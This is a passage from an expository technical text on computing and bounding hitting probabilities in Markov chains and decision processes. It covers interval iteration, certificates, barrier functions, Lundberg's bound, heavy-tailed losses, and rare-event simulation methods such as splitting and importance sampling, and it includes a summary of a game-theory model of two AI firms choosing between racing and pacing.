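Interval iteration adds a second calculation that gives upper bounds. It starts with the value 1 in every state except those already known to have probability 0, and applies the same averaging step. These values never rise and never drop below the true probability. The gap between the upper and lower values therefore limits the error, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. On the 21-state chain, Haddad and Monmege's program stopped after 10,548 rounds with bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), two groups discovered this stopping rule independently, and until about a decade earlier the popular tools had given only lower bounds with no sound rule for stopping.

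The upper values can get stuck at a false solution. With M = max(0.5, M), for instance, a calculation that starts at 1 stays there. The cause is an end component, a set of states in which some policy can keep the process forever (*Of Cores*, 2019). *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) states that, under any policy, the states the process visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Once these sets are removed, the process therefore cannot stay forever in the remaining states.

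Haddad and Monmege remove them before the iteration starts, in a way that depends on the aim:

- When minimising, the manager can stay in such a set outside C and never hit C. Its minimum risk is 0, so they merge all such sets into one safe state.
- When maximising, staying achieves nothing. They merge each set into a single state and keep only the actions that may leave it. If no action can leave, the value is 0.

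After this, the equation has only one solution, and both sequences converge to it. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that the process can finish within I periods from every state and under every policy. The probability that it does so is at least η^I, so the gap after nI rounds is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For the 21-state chain, η = 0.5 and I = 10, so the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.001 after 70,710 rounds, nearly seven times as many as the program needed. For the firm with a constant hazard of 0.001 and no other option, the formula gives exactly 6,905 rounds.

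The method can also find the exact answer if all the transition probabilities are fractions. The answer is then a fraction with a limited denominator, and a narrow enough interval contains only one such fraction. But Haddad and Monmege's bound on the number of rounds contains the factor (1/η)^N for a model with N states, so the bound quickly becomes impractically large as N grows.

### Certificates

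Even a sound method can give a wrong answer if the program that implements it has a bug. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) propose that programs also produce a certificate, a list of numbers that a much simpler program can check.

For an upper bound on the minimum risk, the certificate gives each state a number u(x) between 0 and 1. It must be 1 on C, and outside C it must satisfy

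min over a of Σ P_a(x, y) u(y) ≤ u(x).

This proves that m(x) ≤ u(x), because the values in value iteration start below u and never rise above it. If mₙ is below u, the next round gives at most the left-hand side of the inequality, which is at most u(x).

For the reserve with a ceiling at 4, the true probabilities of ruin from levels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.585, 0.308 and 0.123. The numbers 0.59, 0.312 and 0.125 are a valid certificate, as three short calculations show:

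0.4 + 0.6 × 0.312 = 0.5872 ≤ 0.59,
0.4 × 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.311 ≤ 0.312,
0.4 × 0.312 = 0.1248 ≤ 0.125.

Replacing 0.312 with 0.31 makes the check fail, even though 0.31 is still above the true risk, because the numbers at levels 1 and 3 are too far above the true risks at those levels.

A lower bound needs more than the reversed inequality, because a list with 1 in every state satisfies it even if the process can stay safe forever. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues therefore add a rank for each state, and require a finite rank wherever the claimed lower bound is positive. When minimising, every action in such a state outside C must have a possible next state of lower rank, so no policy can rule out reaching C. When maximising, one such action is enough, but it must also preserve the claimed bound; this requirement excludes the manager who always waits.

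They proved these rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated a verified checker from the proofs. They used certificates to confirm the reference results of a standard set of test problems. Ordinary rounding errors often made a certificate fail, so they rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or moved each value only part of the way to its newly computed value in each iteration.

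*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) instead verifies the program that computes the bounds. A Farkas certificate proves less than the lists above because it confirms only one given bound for the initial state, while a fixed-point certificate gives a bound for every state (*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

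### Average reward and continuous time

*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem into maximizing a long-run average reward. It makes C absorbing and gives a reward of 1 for every period outside C. A path that hits C has only finitely many rewards, so its long-run average is 0, while a path that never hits C has an average of 1. The expected average is therefore the probability of never hitting C, and the policy that maximizes it has the lowest hitting probability. *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018) had already used this link, but with a reward for being in the set.

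For a finite model, a linear program finds the best average. It assigns two numbers to each state, the average g(x) and a second number b(x), called the bias. For every state and action, they must satisfy

g(x) ≥ Σ P_a(x, y) g(y),
g(x) + b(x) ≥ r(x) + Σ P_a(x, y) b(y),

where r(x) is 1 outside C and 0 inside. The program makes g as small as these conditions allow. If the firm can stay in a safe state forever, the second condition reads g + b ≥ 1 + b, which forces g to be at least 1.

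For the firm with a constant hazard of 0.001, setting b = 0 in C and g = 0 turns the second condition into b ≥ 1 + 0.999b, which b = 1,000 satisfies. So the best average is 0 and ruin is certain. This is the correct answer, whereas value iteration stopped at 0.002. The bias of 1,000 is the mean number of periods before ruin. If ruin is certain under every policy, all policies have the same average, but the manager can still use the bias to find the policy under which the firm lasts longest.

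Linear programming needs neither a discount factor nor a stopping tolerance. However, Haddad and Monmege say that it seems unable to handle large systems, which is why most tools use iteration.

In continuous time, actions change the rates at which the process jumps. *The minimal hitting probability of continuous-time controlled Markov systems with countable states* (Li and Li, 2024) shows that the minimum still satisfies the one-step equation, with the probabilities of the jump chain in place of P_a. If every state has finitely many actions, some stationary policy attains the minimum. The paper assumes that every action outside C has a positive jump rate, so the manager can't stop the process there.

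With infinitely many states, the equation may again have false solutions. Controlled branching processes model populations whose members die or reproduce independently. For these processes, Li and Li give an improved set of equations whose only solution is the minimum extinction probability. They use these equations in an algorithm that improves a policy step by step.

### Reaching a goal before the bad set

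A manager who only wants to avoid ruin may do best by doing nothing. More often, she also wants to reach a goal set G before the bad set C. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) mentions aircraft that must reach their destination without colliding, and investors who want to reach a target level of wealth without falling below a floor.

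The largest probability of success, V(x), is 1 on G and 0 on C. Elsewhere, it is the highest average of V at the next state that any action can give. Some stationary policy attains V under three main conditions. The set of actions in each state must be compact (roughly, it includes its own limits). The transition probabilities must vary continuously with the state and the action. The process must reach G or C in finite time whatever the manager does.

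Under the last condition, every path ends in either G or C, so maximising the chance of success is the same as minimising the chance of ruin. Without it, the two aims can conflict, because waiting forever avoids ruin but never reaches the goal. Ávila and Junca solve the reach-avoid problem without this condition, for countable sets of states and actions, by using long-run averages.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called a policy thrifty if its actions never reduce the best chance of success still available, and equalizing if it eventually turns that chance into success. An optimal policy must be both. The manager who could sell today but always waits is thrifty, because a certain sale remains available, but she is not equalizing, because she never sells.

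### Cautious and bold play

Suppose the manager has 2 units, wants 4 and is ruined at 0. Each bet wins or loses the amount staked. Cautious play stakes one unit at a time, while bold play stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

| Chance of winning each bet | Ruin with unit bets | Ruin with one bet of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.6 |

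Caution is safer when the odds are good and more dangerous when they are bad. To see why, consider the total amount she stakes. With a 0.4 chance of winning, each unit staked loses 0.2 units on average. Her final wealth is either 0 or 4, so its average is 4 times the probability of success, and

probability of success = (2 − 0.2 × average total stake) / 4.

Bold play stakes 2 units in total. Cautious play stakes 3.846 units on average, which equals the mean time for the reserve with a ceiling. By symmetry, that mean is the same whether the chance of winning each bet is 0.4 or 0.6. When the chance is 0.4, the formula gives a success probability of 0.4 for bold play and 0.308 for cautious play. When it is 0.6, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, so staking more in total raises the probability of success.

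Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal when even-money bets are unfavourable and the gambler can stake any amount up to her whole fortune. This supports boldness only if she needs to reach the goal. If she would be content to keep her 2 units, she should not bet at all.

With a 0.4 chance of winning, value iteration selects a unit bet at level 2 for the first five rounds, because small bets delay ruin, and switches to the bold bet in the sixth. A manager who only cares about surviving the next five periods should therefore make small bets even at bad odds.

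With a 0.6 chance of winning, smaller stakes reduce the risk further. Betting half a unit lowers the probability of ruin from 0.308 to 0.165, and betting a tenth of a unit lowers it to about 0.0003. If she can make her stakes as small as she likes, the infimum of this probability is 0, but no positive stake attains it. A stake of zero would attain it, but she would then never reach 4.

### Opponents

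Other people's choices may also affect the process. If an opponent wants the catastrophe and acts after seeing the manager's action, the one-step equation outside C becomes

v(x) = min over a of max over b of Σ P_ab(x, y) v(y),

where b is the opponent's action.

If the two act at the same time, the manager may need to choose at random. Suppose she can guard one of two gates, and an attacker tries one gate, once. If she always guards the same gate, an attacker who knows this is certain to get in. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, he gets in with probability 1/2 whichever gate he tries.

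*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for value iteration in games where players move simultaneously. The method finds sets of states where play could get stuck and lowers their upper bounds to the best value a player could get by leaving. It does this because merging states no longer works when players may need to randomise.

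### Two firms with one disaster

Many rivals do not want a catastrophe but are willing to risk one for profit. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a game between two such firms to study when they would slow down without government intervention. Calls from leaders of AI companies to slow AI development prompted the paper.

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on making AI safe, rises at a fixed speed g < 1. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate that does not fall as the firm gets further above the threshold, and permanently ends both firms' profits. Before disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. Both firms discount future profits at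 a rate r.

Suppose for simplicity that the hazard rate is a constant λ above the threshold. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses growth of (1 − g)α from its own development but gains (1 − g)β because its rival also slows. Pacing together is therefore worth more than racing together if λ > (1 − g)(α − β). A firm ahead of a rival that always races gets no such gain, so slowing down to avoid the hazard for a while is worthwhile only if λ > (1 − g)α.

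These two cutoffs separate three regimes. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. Their main results are about equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and threshold, and neither firm can gain by changing its strategy.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
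|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to one | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing but not racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the firms start level at the threshold, pacing keeps the hazard at 0, so disaster never happens. If they race forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and disaster is certain. So in the middle regime, the same hazard and profits can lead to a hitting probability of 0 or 1, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

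A more dangerous technology can thus lead to a safer outcome, because a higher hazard favours pacing. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if the threshold starts too far behind, the firms find it more profitable to keep racing than to wait.

Even when firms can base their choices on the whole history of the game, permanent racing is the only equilibrium outcome from a tie at the threshold if the hazard is low enough and discounting is strong enough. Under other conditions, including r > α and g > 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. This limit holds because each firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing at suitable moments and relying on its rival's interest in survival. Too much risk would reduce the firms' payoffs below this guarantee, so no equilibrium can expose them to it.

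In the model, safety progresses at a known speed whatever the firms do, and everyone can see where the threshold lies. Real firms may disagree about both. The only cost of disaster in the model is the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about society's losses.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In a version of the game where each firm sees its rival's new capability only after a fixed delay, a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the delay. If the effective hazard is at least the lower cutoff and the hazard rate always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however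 long the delay.

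## What can be shown when the equations cannot be solved?

The methods so far need either equations that a known formula solves or few enough states to store. A robot arm with six joints has twelve continuous coordinates, a position and a speed for each joint. Cutting each coordinate into only 20 cells gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ states, too many for value iteration. An analyst can still prove an upper bound on the hitting probability, approximate the probability when C is hard to reach, or estimate it by simulation.

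### Proving an upper bound

The certificates for finite models were lists of numbers, one for each state. On a larger state space, a formula can replace the list. Suppose that a function V has these properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state, and V(x) ≥ 1 on C.
- From any state x outside C, the average of V at the next state is at most V(x).

Then h(x) ≤ V(x). Such a function is a supermartingale certificate, because a supermartingale is a random sequence that never rises on average. To prove the bound, follow the process until it hits C and freeze it there:

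1. No step raises the average of V, so after n periods the average over all paths is still at most V(x).
2. By then, a share P(τ ≤ n) of the paths have frozen in C, where V is at least 1. On the other paths V is at least 0. The average is therefore at least P(τ ≤ n).
3. So P(τ ≤ n) ≤ V(x) for every n, and letting n grow gives h(x) ≤ V(x).

For the reserve, the exact solution (2/3)ⁱ meets both conditions, so the bound from 2 units is the true probability of ruin, 4/9. The rougher guess 0.7ⁱ also meets them, because it is multiplied by about 0.991 on average at each step, so the risk from 2 units is at most 0.49.

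The condition V ≥ 0 is essential. Without it, we could use the function 1 − i, which equals 1 at level 0 and falls by 0.2 on average in each period, and wrongly conclude that a reserve of 1 unit has no risk. The true risk is 2/3.

The hitting probability h always meets the conditions, so a perfect certificate exists for every process, but it is hard to find a good one without knowing h. If the inequality holds for every action the manager could take, the bound holds for every policy.

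Many processes are certain to hit C eventually. Every certificate for them is at least 1 everywhere, which proves nothing, but a deadline makes a useful bound possible. If V may rise by up to c on average in each step, the same argument gives

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ V(x) + cT.

The simplest choice is V = 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. Then c is the largest chance of entering C in one step. If this chance is one in a billion, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most one in a million.

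Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give a more general version. They let the average of V after one step be as high as V(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1. Setting α = 1 gives the bound V(x) + βT. If 1/α + β < 1, the bound is

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ 1 − (1 − V(x))(1 − β)ᵀ.

Suppose a machine drifts from its set point. In each period its deviation halves and then receives a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The machine fails if the deviation reaches 10 in either direction. With V(x) = x²/100, the average value of V after one period is V(x)/4 + 0.01. A machine that starts at its set point therefore fails within ten periods with probability at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096.

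If the shocks are normal, the true probability is below 1 in 10¹⁶. But the certificate uses only their mean and variance, and for some shocks the bound is exact. For example, a shock that is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With these shocks, the machine fails within ten periods with probability 0.096, which equals the bound. A better bound therefore needs more information about large shocks.

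### Lundberg's bound

Insurers have long used a certificate of this kind. Suppose that a reserve of u changes in each period by a random amount Y. The changes are independent, have the same distribution and have a positive mean, and ruin means falling to 0 or below. Try V(x) = exp(−θx) with θ > 0. This is at least 1 whenever x ≤ 0. One period multiplies its average by E[exp(−θY)], so V is a certificate if that factor is at most 1. The largest such θ gives the best bound:

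h(u) ≤ exp(−θu).

This is Lundberg's bound, named after the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg. For the reserve that moves one unit at a time, exp(−θ) = 2/3, so the bound is again (2/3)ᵘ.

If Y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−θY)] = exp(−θμ + θ²σ²/2). This equals 1 when θ = 2μ/σ², which is 1/8 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. A reserve of 40 then has a ruin probability of at most exp(−5) = 0.0067. The true value is about 0.005. The bound is a little high because a ruined reserve usually ends below 0, where V is greater than 1, but the proof replaces V with 1.

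The formula also roughly shows which remedy helps most. Doubling the reserve or the average gain squares the bound, reducing it to 0.000045. Halving the standard deviation multiplies θ by four, reducing the bound to about 2 in a billion.

### p-safety and the search for certificates

Control engineers call such certificates barrier certificates. Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris use them in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (2021) to study p-safety. A state is p-safe if the process, starting there, has probability at most p of hitting the unsafe set before it leaves a given region S. Leaving S counts as success, as when a ship reaches port. If V is a certificate up to that exit, the hitting probability from any starting set is at most the largest value of V on the starting set divided by the smallest value of V on the unsafe set.

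In one example, the region S contains states 1, 2 and 3, and state 3 is unsafe. From state 1, the process stays with probability 0.3, moves to 2 with probability 0.4 and leaves S with probability 0.3. From state 2, it stays with probability 0.4, moves to 3 with probability 0.1 and leaves S with probability 0.5. The exact risks are 2/21 from state 1 and 1/6 from state 2. The values 0.12, 0.2 and 1 form a valid certificate because, counting exit from S as 0, the average value after one step is 0.116 from state 1, which is below 0.12, and 0.18 from state 2, which is below 0.2. This proves that both states are 0.2-safe.

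For a finite chain, a linear program finds the best certificate V by minimising p subject to V ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, V ≤ p on the starting set and V not rising on average. Bujorianu and colleagues prove that the minimum equals the largest hitting probability from the starting set. They also note that the state-by-state minimum of two certificates is also a certificate, so an analyst can combine functions that work well in different states. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) extends p-safety to Markov decision processes, where the risk depends on the policy.

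With a continuous state space, the analyst must choose a family of functions to search. Chen and colleagues use polynomials. The conditions on V then require certain other polynomials to be non-negative, and a computer can guarantee this by writing them as sums of squares. This turns the search into a standard optimisation problem, but a low-degree polynomial may be too simple to give a useful bound.

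Neural networks are more flexible but harder to check. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train one to prove that a controlled system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe set. A learner proposes a network V and may also adjust the policy. A verifier then checks V on a grid of points and uses a bound on V's slope to cover the gaps between them. If the check fails, the verifier either refines the grid or sends the failing points back to the learner.

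Proving a high safety level requires a steep V. Badings and colleagues scale V to be at most 1 at the start, so proving success with probability 0.999999 requires values of at least a million on the unsafe set. Checking a function this steep needs a very fine grid. They therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter bounds on how steep the network can be.

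With both changes, the method verified a success probability of 99.9999 per cent on four two-dimensional tasks, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. On one of these tasks, balancing a pendulum, the method without the changes took 721 seconds to verify 80 per cent and failed at every higher level tried. More dimensions remain a problem, and with four, the improved method verified 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. A failed attempt does not show that the policy is unsafe, because a certificate may exist that the learner did not find.

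Two later papers present methods meant to shorten the loop between learner and verifier. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the training, so that a training loss of zero proves the certificate valid. The method is for systems described without probabilities, where the certificate separates the unsafe states from every state the system can reach.

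Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, build a certificate from a policy's expected discounted reward, which reinforcement learning already estimates. If the policy earns a reward of 1 for each period in a goal set, this value rises on average until the process reaches the set. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, gives a function that falls on average. Under suitable conditions, this function proves that the policy meets its specification with probability 1, so it gives no bound for a policy that sometimes fails. They tested the idea on small grids, where they could compute the values exactly. A learned value function would contain errors, so it would still need a separate check.

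Methods that give up the guarantee can handle far larger systems. *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* estimates the averages in the finite-horizon recursion from observed transitions, and applies this to a simulated million-dimensional system of drones. With M observations, the theoretical error shrinks like M to the power −1/4, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many observations. The estimate may be above or below the true probability.

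### Hitting times that are nearly exponential

If the process rarely visits C, the whole distribution of τ often has a simple approximate form:

P(τ ≤ T) ≈ 1 − exp(−T/m), where m is the mean of τ.

To see why, we can divide time into long blocks. We assume that the process's starting point has almost no effect on it well before the first block ends, and that the chance q of hitting C during a block is tiny. Then every block is nearly a fresh trial with the same chance q, and the probability of avoiding C for k blocks is close to (1 − q)ᵏ, which is approximately exp(−kq).

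Suppose the owners of the reserve withdraw everything above 20 units, so that a gain at level 20 leaves the reserve at 20. Ruin is now certain. Let eᵢ be the mean time to fall from level i to level i − 1. At level 20, e₂₀ = 1/0.4 = 2.5. At lower levels, conditioning on the first step gives eᵢ = 2.5 + 1.5eᵢ₊₁. Adding the twenty terms gives a mean time to ruin of about 49,800 periods from level 20. By the exponential formula, the risk of ruin within 10,000 periods is about 18 per cent.

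The approximation requires several conditions, and each can fail:

- The process must keep returning to its usual states. The reserve without a ceiling drifts away from 0 forever, so it is ruined fairly early or never.
- It must start well away from C. If the reserve with withdrawals starts at 2 units, it has about a 44 per cent chance of ruin before it first climbs to 20. If it gets to 20, it lasts about 49,800 more periods on average.
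- It must forget its past much faster than it hits C. The firm that joins one of two markets permanently never does, so its survival curve is a mixture of two exponentials.

### Many small losses or one large one

Lundberg's bound requires E[exp(−θY)] to be finite for some θ > 0, so the probability of a large loss must fall at least exponentially with its size. Probabilists call such losses light-tailed. Heavy-tailed losses, such as those whose probability falls as a power of their size, have no such θ.

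Light-tailed and heavy-tailed processes reach the bad set C differently. With light tails, the whole path deviates slightly from normal, while with heavy tails, a few components fail extremely and the rest of the path looks ordinary. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) calls these the "conspiracy principle" and the "catastrophe principle" respectively.

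The one-unit reserve shows the conspiracy exactly. Among the paths that end in ruin, the chance that the next step is a loss is

P(i, i − 1) × h(i − 1)/h(i) = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

A reserve that will be ruined behaves as if the odds of gains and losses were swapped. In the normal example, Lundberg's θ similarly implies that the paths leading to ruin look as if the mean change were −1 instead of 1. A reserve of 40 therefore typically takes about 40 periods to run out, which gives a manager who watches the accounts some time to react.

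Suppose the reserve still gains 1 unit a period on average, but the chance of a loss larger than x in one period is x⁻³ for large x. After n ordinary periods the reserve is near 40 + n, and a single loss of that size ruins it. The probability of ruin is therefore roughly the sum of (40 + n)⁻³ over all n, which is about 1/(2 × 40²), or 0.0003. This approximation is better for larger starting reserves. Doubling the starting reserve divides the risk by only four, while in the normal example it divides the bound by about 150. There is also no gradual decline to warn of ruin.

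Capping each loss can increase the number of large losses needed for a catastrophe. If reinsurance limits every claim to 25 units, ruining an insurer with reserves of 40 takes two large claims close together. With a limit of 15, it takes three. Wang and Rhee prove that the disaster then usually happens through the smallest sufficient number of large jumps. If one large jump has a small probability ε, the probability of disaster is roughly proportional to ε² when two jumps are needed and ε³ when three are needed. The risk therefore drops sharply when lowering the cap makes another jump necessary, as it does here at 20. Wang and Rhee's motivation is the training of neural networks, where engineers often cap unusually large steps.

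The tails also affect how much reducing the noise helps keep a process in a safe region. As the noise shrinks, the mean time to leave the region grows exponentially if the noise is light-tailed, but only as a power law if it is heavy-tailed. A model with normal shocks can therefore greatly overestimate how long a system with heavy-tailed shocks will stay safe, even if the model has the right variance.

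### Plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a hitting probability is to simulate the process n times and count the share of runs that hit C. If the true probability is p, the standard deviation of this share, relative to p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)).

Estimating a probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10 per cent needs n = 10⁸ runs, so that the expected number of hits, np, is 100. A reserve of 34 units gives a ruin probability of about this size, (2/3)³⁴. Runs that avoid ruin never end, but the analyst can stop a run at level 60 because, by the certificate (2/3)ⁱ, the remaining risk there is below 1 in 10¹⁰.

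Often none of the runs hits the bad set. If the true probability of a hit is p, n runs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This is below 5 per cent once np exceeds 3, so n runs without a hit give a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n. A thousand such runs are therefore consistent with a risk of 0.3 per cent. Supporting a claim that the risk is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a hit.

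Large models take too much computation to run many times. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which the main circulation of the Atlantic Ocean collapsed in two of ten simulated runs. The estimated probability of collapse is therefore 20 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 3 to 56 per cent.

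### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into steps that are not rare. The analyst chooses levels between the start and C, each harder to reach than the last. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which the probability of reaching C is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level, given that the process has reached the one before.

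Suppose there are six levels, the last of them C, and each has a conditional probability of 0.1. The method works as follows:

1. Start n runs and record the share that reach the first level, along with the state in which each one arrives.
2. Start n new runs from those recorded states, chosen at random, and record the share that reach the second level.
3. Continue to the sixth level and multiply the six shares.

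In the ideal case, the squared relative errors of the stages add up, and each is 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n, so the total for six stages is 54/n. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 54/n = 0.01, so each stage needs n = 5,400 runs and all six need 32,400. Plain simulation needs about 3,000 times as many. For the reserve of 34 units, levels at 28, 23, 17, 11, 6 and 0 come close to this ideal.

Abbot, Webber and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics*, applied a related method to the solar system. Planetary orbits are chaotic, and there is a small chance that Mercury's will become unstable. Earlier work had used many direct simulations to estimate this chance for 3 to 5 billion years from now, but instability before then was too rare to measure accurately. Abbot and colleagues estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for the next 2 billion years, using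 up to 100 times less computation than direct simulation. By the formula for plain simulation, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10 per cent would take about a million runs.

The ideal case assumes that a run's chance of hitting C depends only on the level it has reached. This is true for the one-unit reserve, where each level is a single state. In most models a level contains many states, some much more dangerous than others. The analyst then has to define progress by a score function, and the best score is the hitting probability itself, which is what she is trying to find.

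Esclapez and colleagues face this problem in a model of the Atlantic circulation with about 10,000 variables. They define the onset of a collapse as the first entry into the set of states from which the model, without further noise, would settle into its collapsed state. Nobody can write that set down, so they test each run by switching off the noise at the deadline and checking which state the model settles into.

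An adaptive version of splitting repeatedly discards the runs with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of better ones. A poor score slows this process and may stop it from finishing in the available computing time. One remedy is to begin with a rough score, use the resulting runs to estimate a better one, and repeat. In reported tests, the improved score outperformed existing ones and gave low-variance estimates even when the noise was weak.

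A bad score can also produce an answer that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose that the reserve of 34 also has a one-in-a-million chance of a sudden claim in its first period that would ruin it at once. The total risk is then about two in a million. With 5,400 runs in the first stage, the claim appears in only about 1 experiment in 200. The other experiments return about one in a million, half the true risk. Repeating one of them a few times would probably give similar results, which would create false confidence. When the claim does appear, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 5,400, some 90 times too high. The method is still right on average, but the levels do not make it any easier to sample a route that skips them.

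Short events cause a different difficulty, which *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) studies in extreme weather. Copies of a run start out the same and need time to diverge. If the simulation copies a run only when a storm is already under way, the storm may pass before the copies differ. The remedy is to go back and copy the run earlier, but the analyst has to choose how much earlier, because copies made too early may not produce the storm at all.

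### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates a process that hits C more often than the true one. To correct for the change, each run that hits C returns a weight, which is the probability of its path under the true process divided by its probability under the simulated one. Runs that miss C return 0. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the hitting probability if the simulated process can follow every path by which the true process can reach C.

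Suppose the reserve is simulated with the odds swapped, so that losses have probability 0.6 and gains have probability 0.4. Each loss then multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and each gain multiplies it by 3/2. A path from x to 0 has exactly x more losses than gains, so its weight is (2/3)ˣ. Ruin is certain under the swapped odds, so every run ends with this weight, and a single run gives the exact probability of ruin. A run from 34 units takes 170 periods on average.

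The same change works almost as well for the normal steps with mean 1 and standard deviation 4. If the simulated mean is −1, a step of y contributes a factor of exp(y/8). A run from 40 that ends at a level z ≤ 0 returns exp(−5) × exp(z/8). Because z ≤ 0, no run returns more than exp(−5), which proves Lundberg's bound a second time. The returned values vary only with how far the reserve falls below 0, so a modest number of runs is enough.

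Both examples work because the simulated process matches the paths that lead to ruin. In general, the perfect choice is to move from x to y with probability P(x, y)h(y)/h(x), which again requires knowing h. An approximation may be good enough, but pushing the process too hard towards C can be worse than not pushing it at all.

Suppose the analyst simulates losses with probability 0.9 and starts the reserve at 2 units. Then 81 per cent of runs consist of two straight losses and return 0.198, less than half of the true 0.444. The rest of the average comes from rare, longer paths with very large weights, because each extra gain and loss multiplies the weight by 2.67. The variance is infinite whenever the simulated chance of a loss is above 0.64. A small experiment will usually give too low an answer, and the spread of its results will not reveal the problem.

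When losses are heavy-tailed, it is harder to choose a good process to simulate. Ruin usually comes from a single large loss, and making many small losses more likely does little to produce one. If the simulated process cannot produce such a loss at all, the estimated probability of ruin stays too low however many runs the analyst makes.

One safeguard is to use the true process for a random tenth of the runs and to calculate every weight from the mixture of the two processes. The mixture gives each path at least a tenth of its true probability, so no weight can exceed 10 and the variance is finite. But when the true probability is one in a million, a single weight of 10 among 10,000 runs would still give an estimate 1,000 times too high.

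## What if the probabilities or the bad set are uncertain?

So far, we have mostly assumed that the analyst knows both the transition probabilities and the bad set. In practice, she estimates the probabilities from records or expert judgment, and she may not know where the bad set begins. More simulation reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a wrong model.

### Small errors in the model

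Suppose a model assigns a firm a hazard of 0 in every period, so its ultimate hitting probability is 0. We cannot prove from past data that the hazard is exactly 0, and if it is actually a positive constant, however small, the ultimate probability is 1.

The finite-horizon probability cannot jump like this. Let η be the one-step error, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of next states from the same current state. If both models start in the same state, we can simulate them with shared random numbers so that, whenever they are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. The probability that they separate within T steps is then at most Tη, so their values of P(τ ≤ T) differ by at most Tη.

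For the reserve that starts at 2 units, lowering the chance of a gain from 0.6 to 0.59 is a one-step error of 0.01, so the risk of ruin within six periods can change by at most 0.06. It rises from 0.283 to 0.299. The probability of ever being ruined also changes smoothly here, from 0.444 to 0.483. But adding a one-in-a-billion chance per period of a claim that wipes out the reserve, however large the reserve is, makes eventual ruin certain.

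In a finite chain, a small change in the transition probabilities can make the ultimate probability h jump only if it makes an impossible transition possible, or the reverse. Even without a jump, h can be very sensitive to small errors in those probabilities. Suppose that in each period a firm fails with probability a, becomes permanently safe with probability b, and otherwise stays as it is. Then h = a/(a + b). If a and b are both one in a million, h is 0.5. If b is really one in a hundred million, h is 0.99, so an error of less than one in a million in b nearly doubles h.

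### Sets of transition matrices

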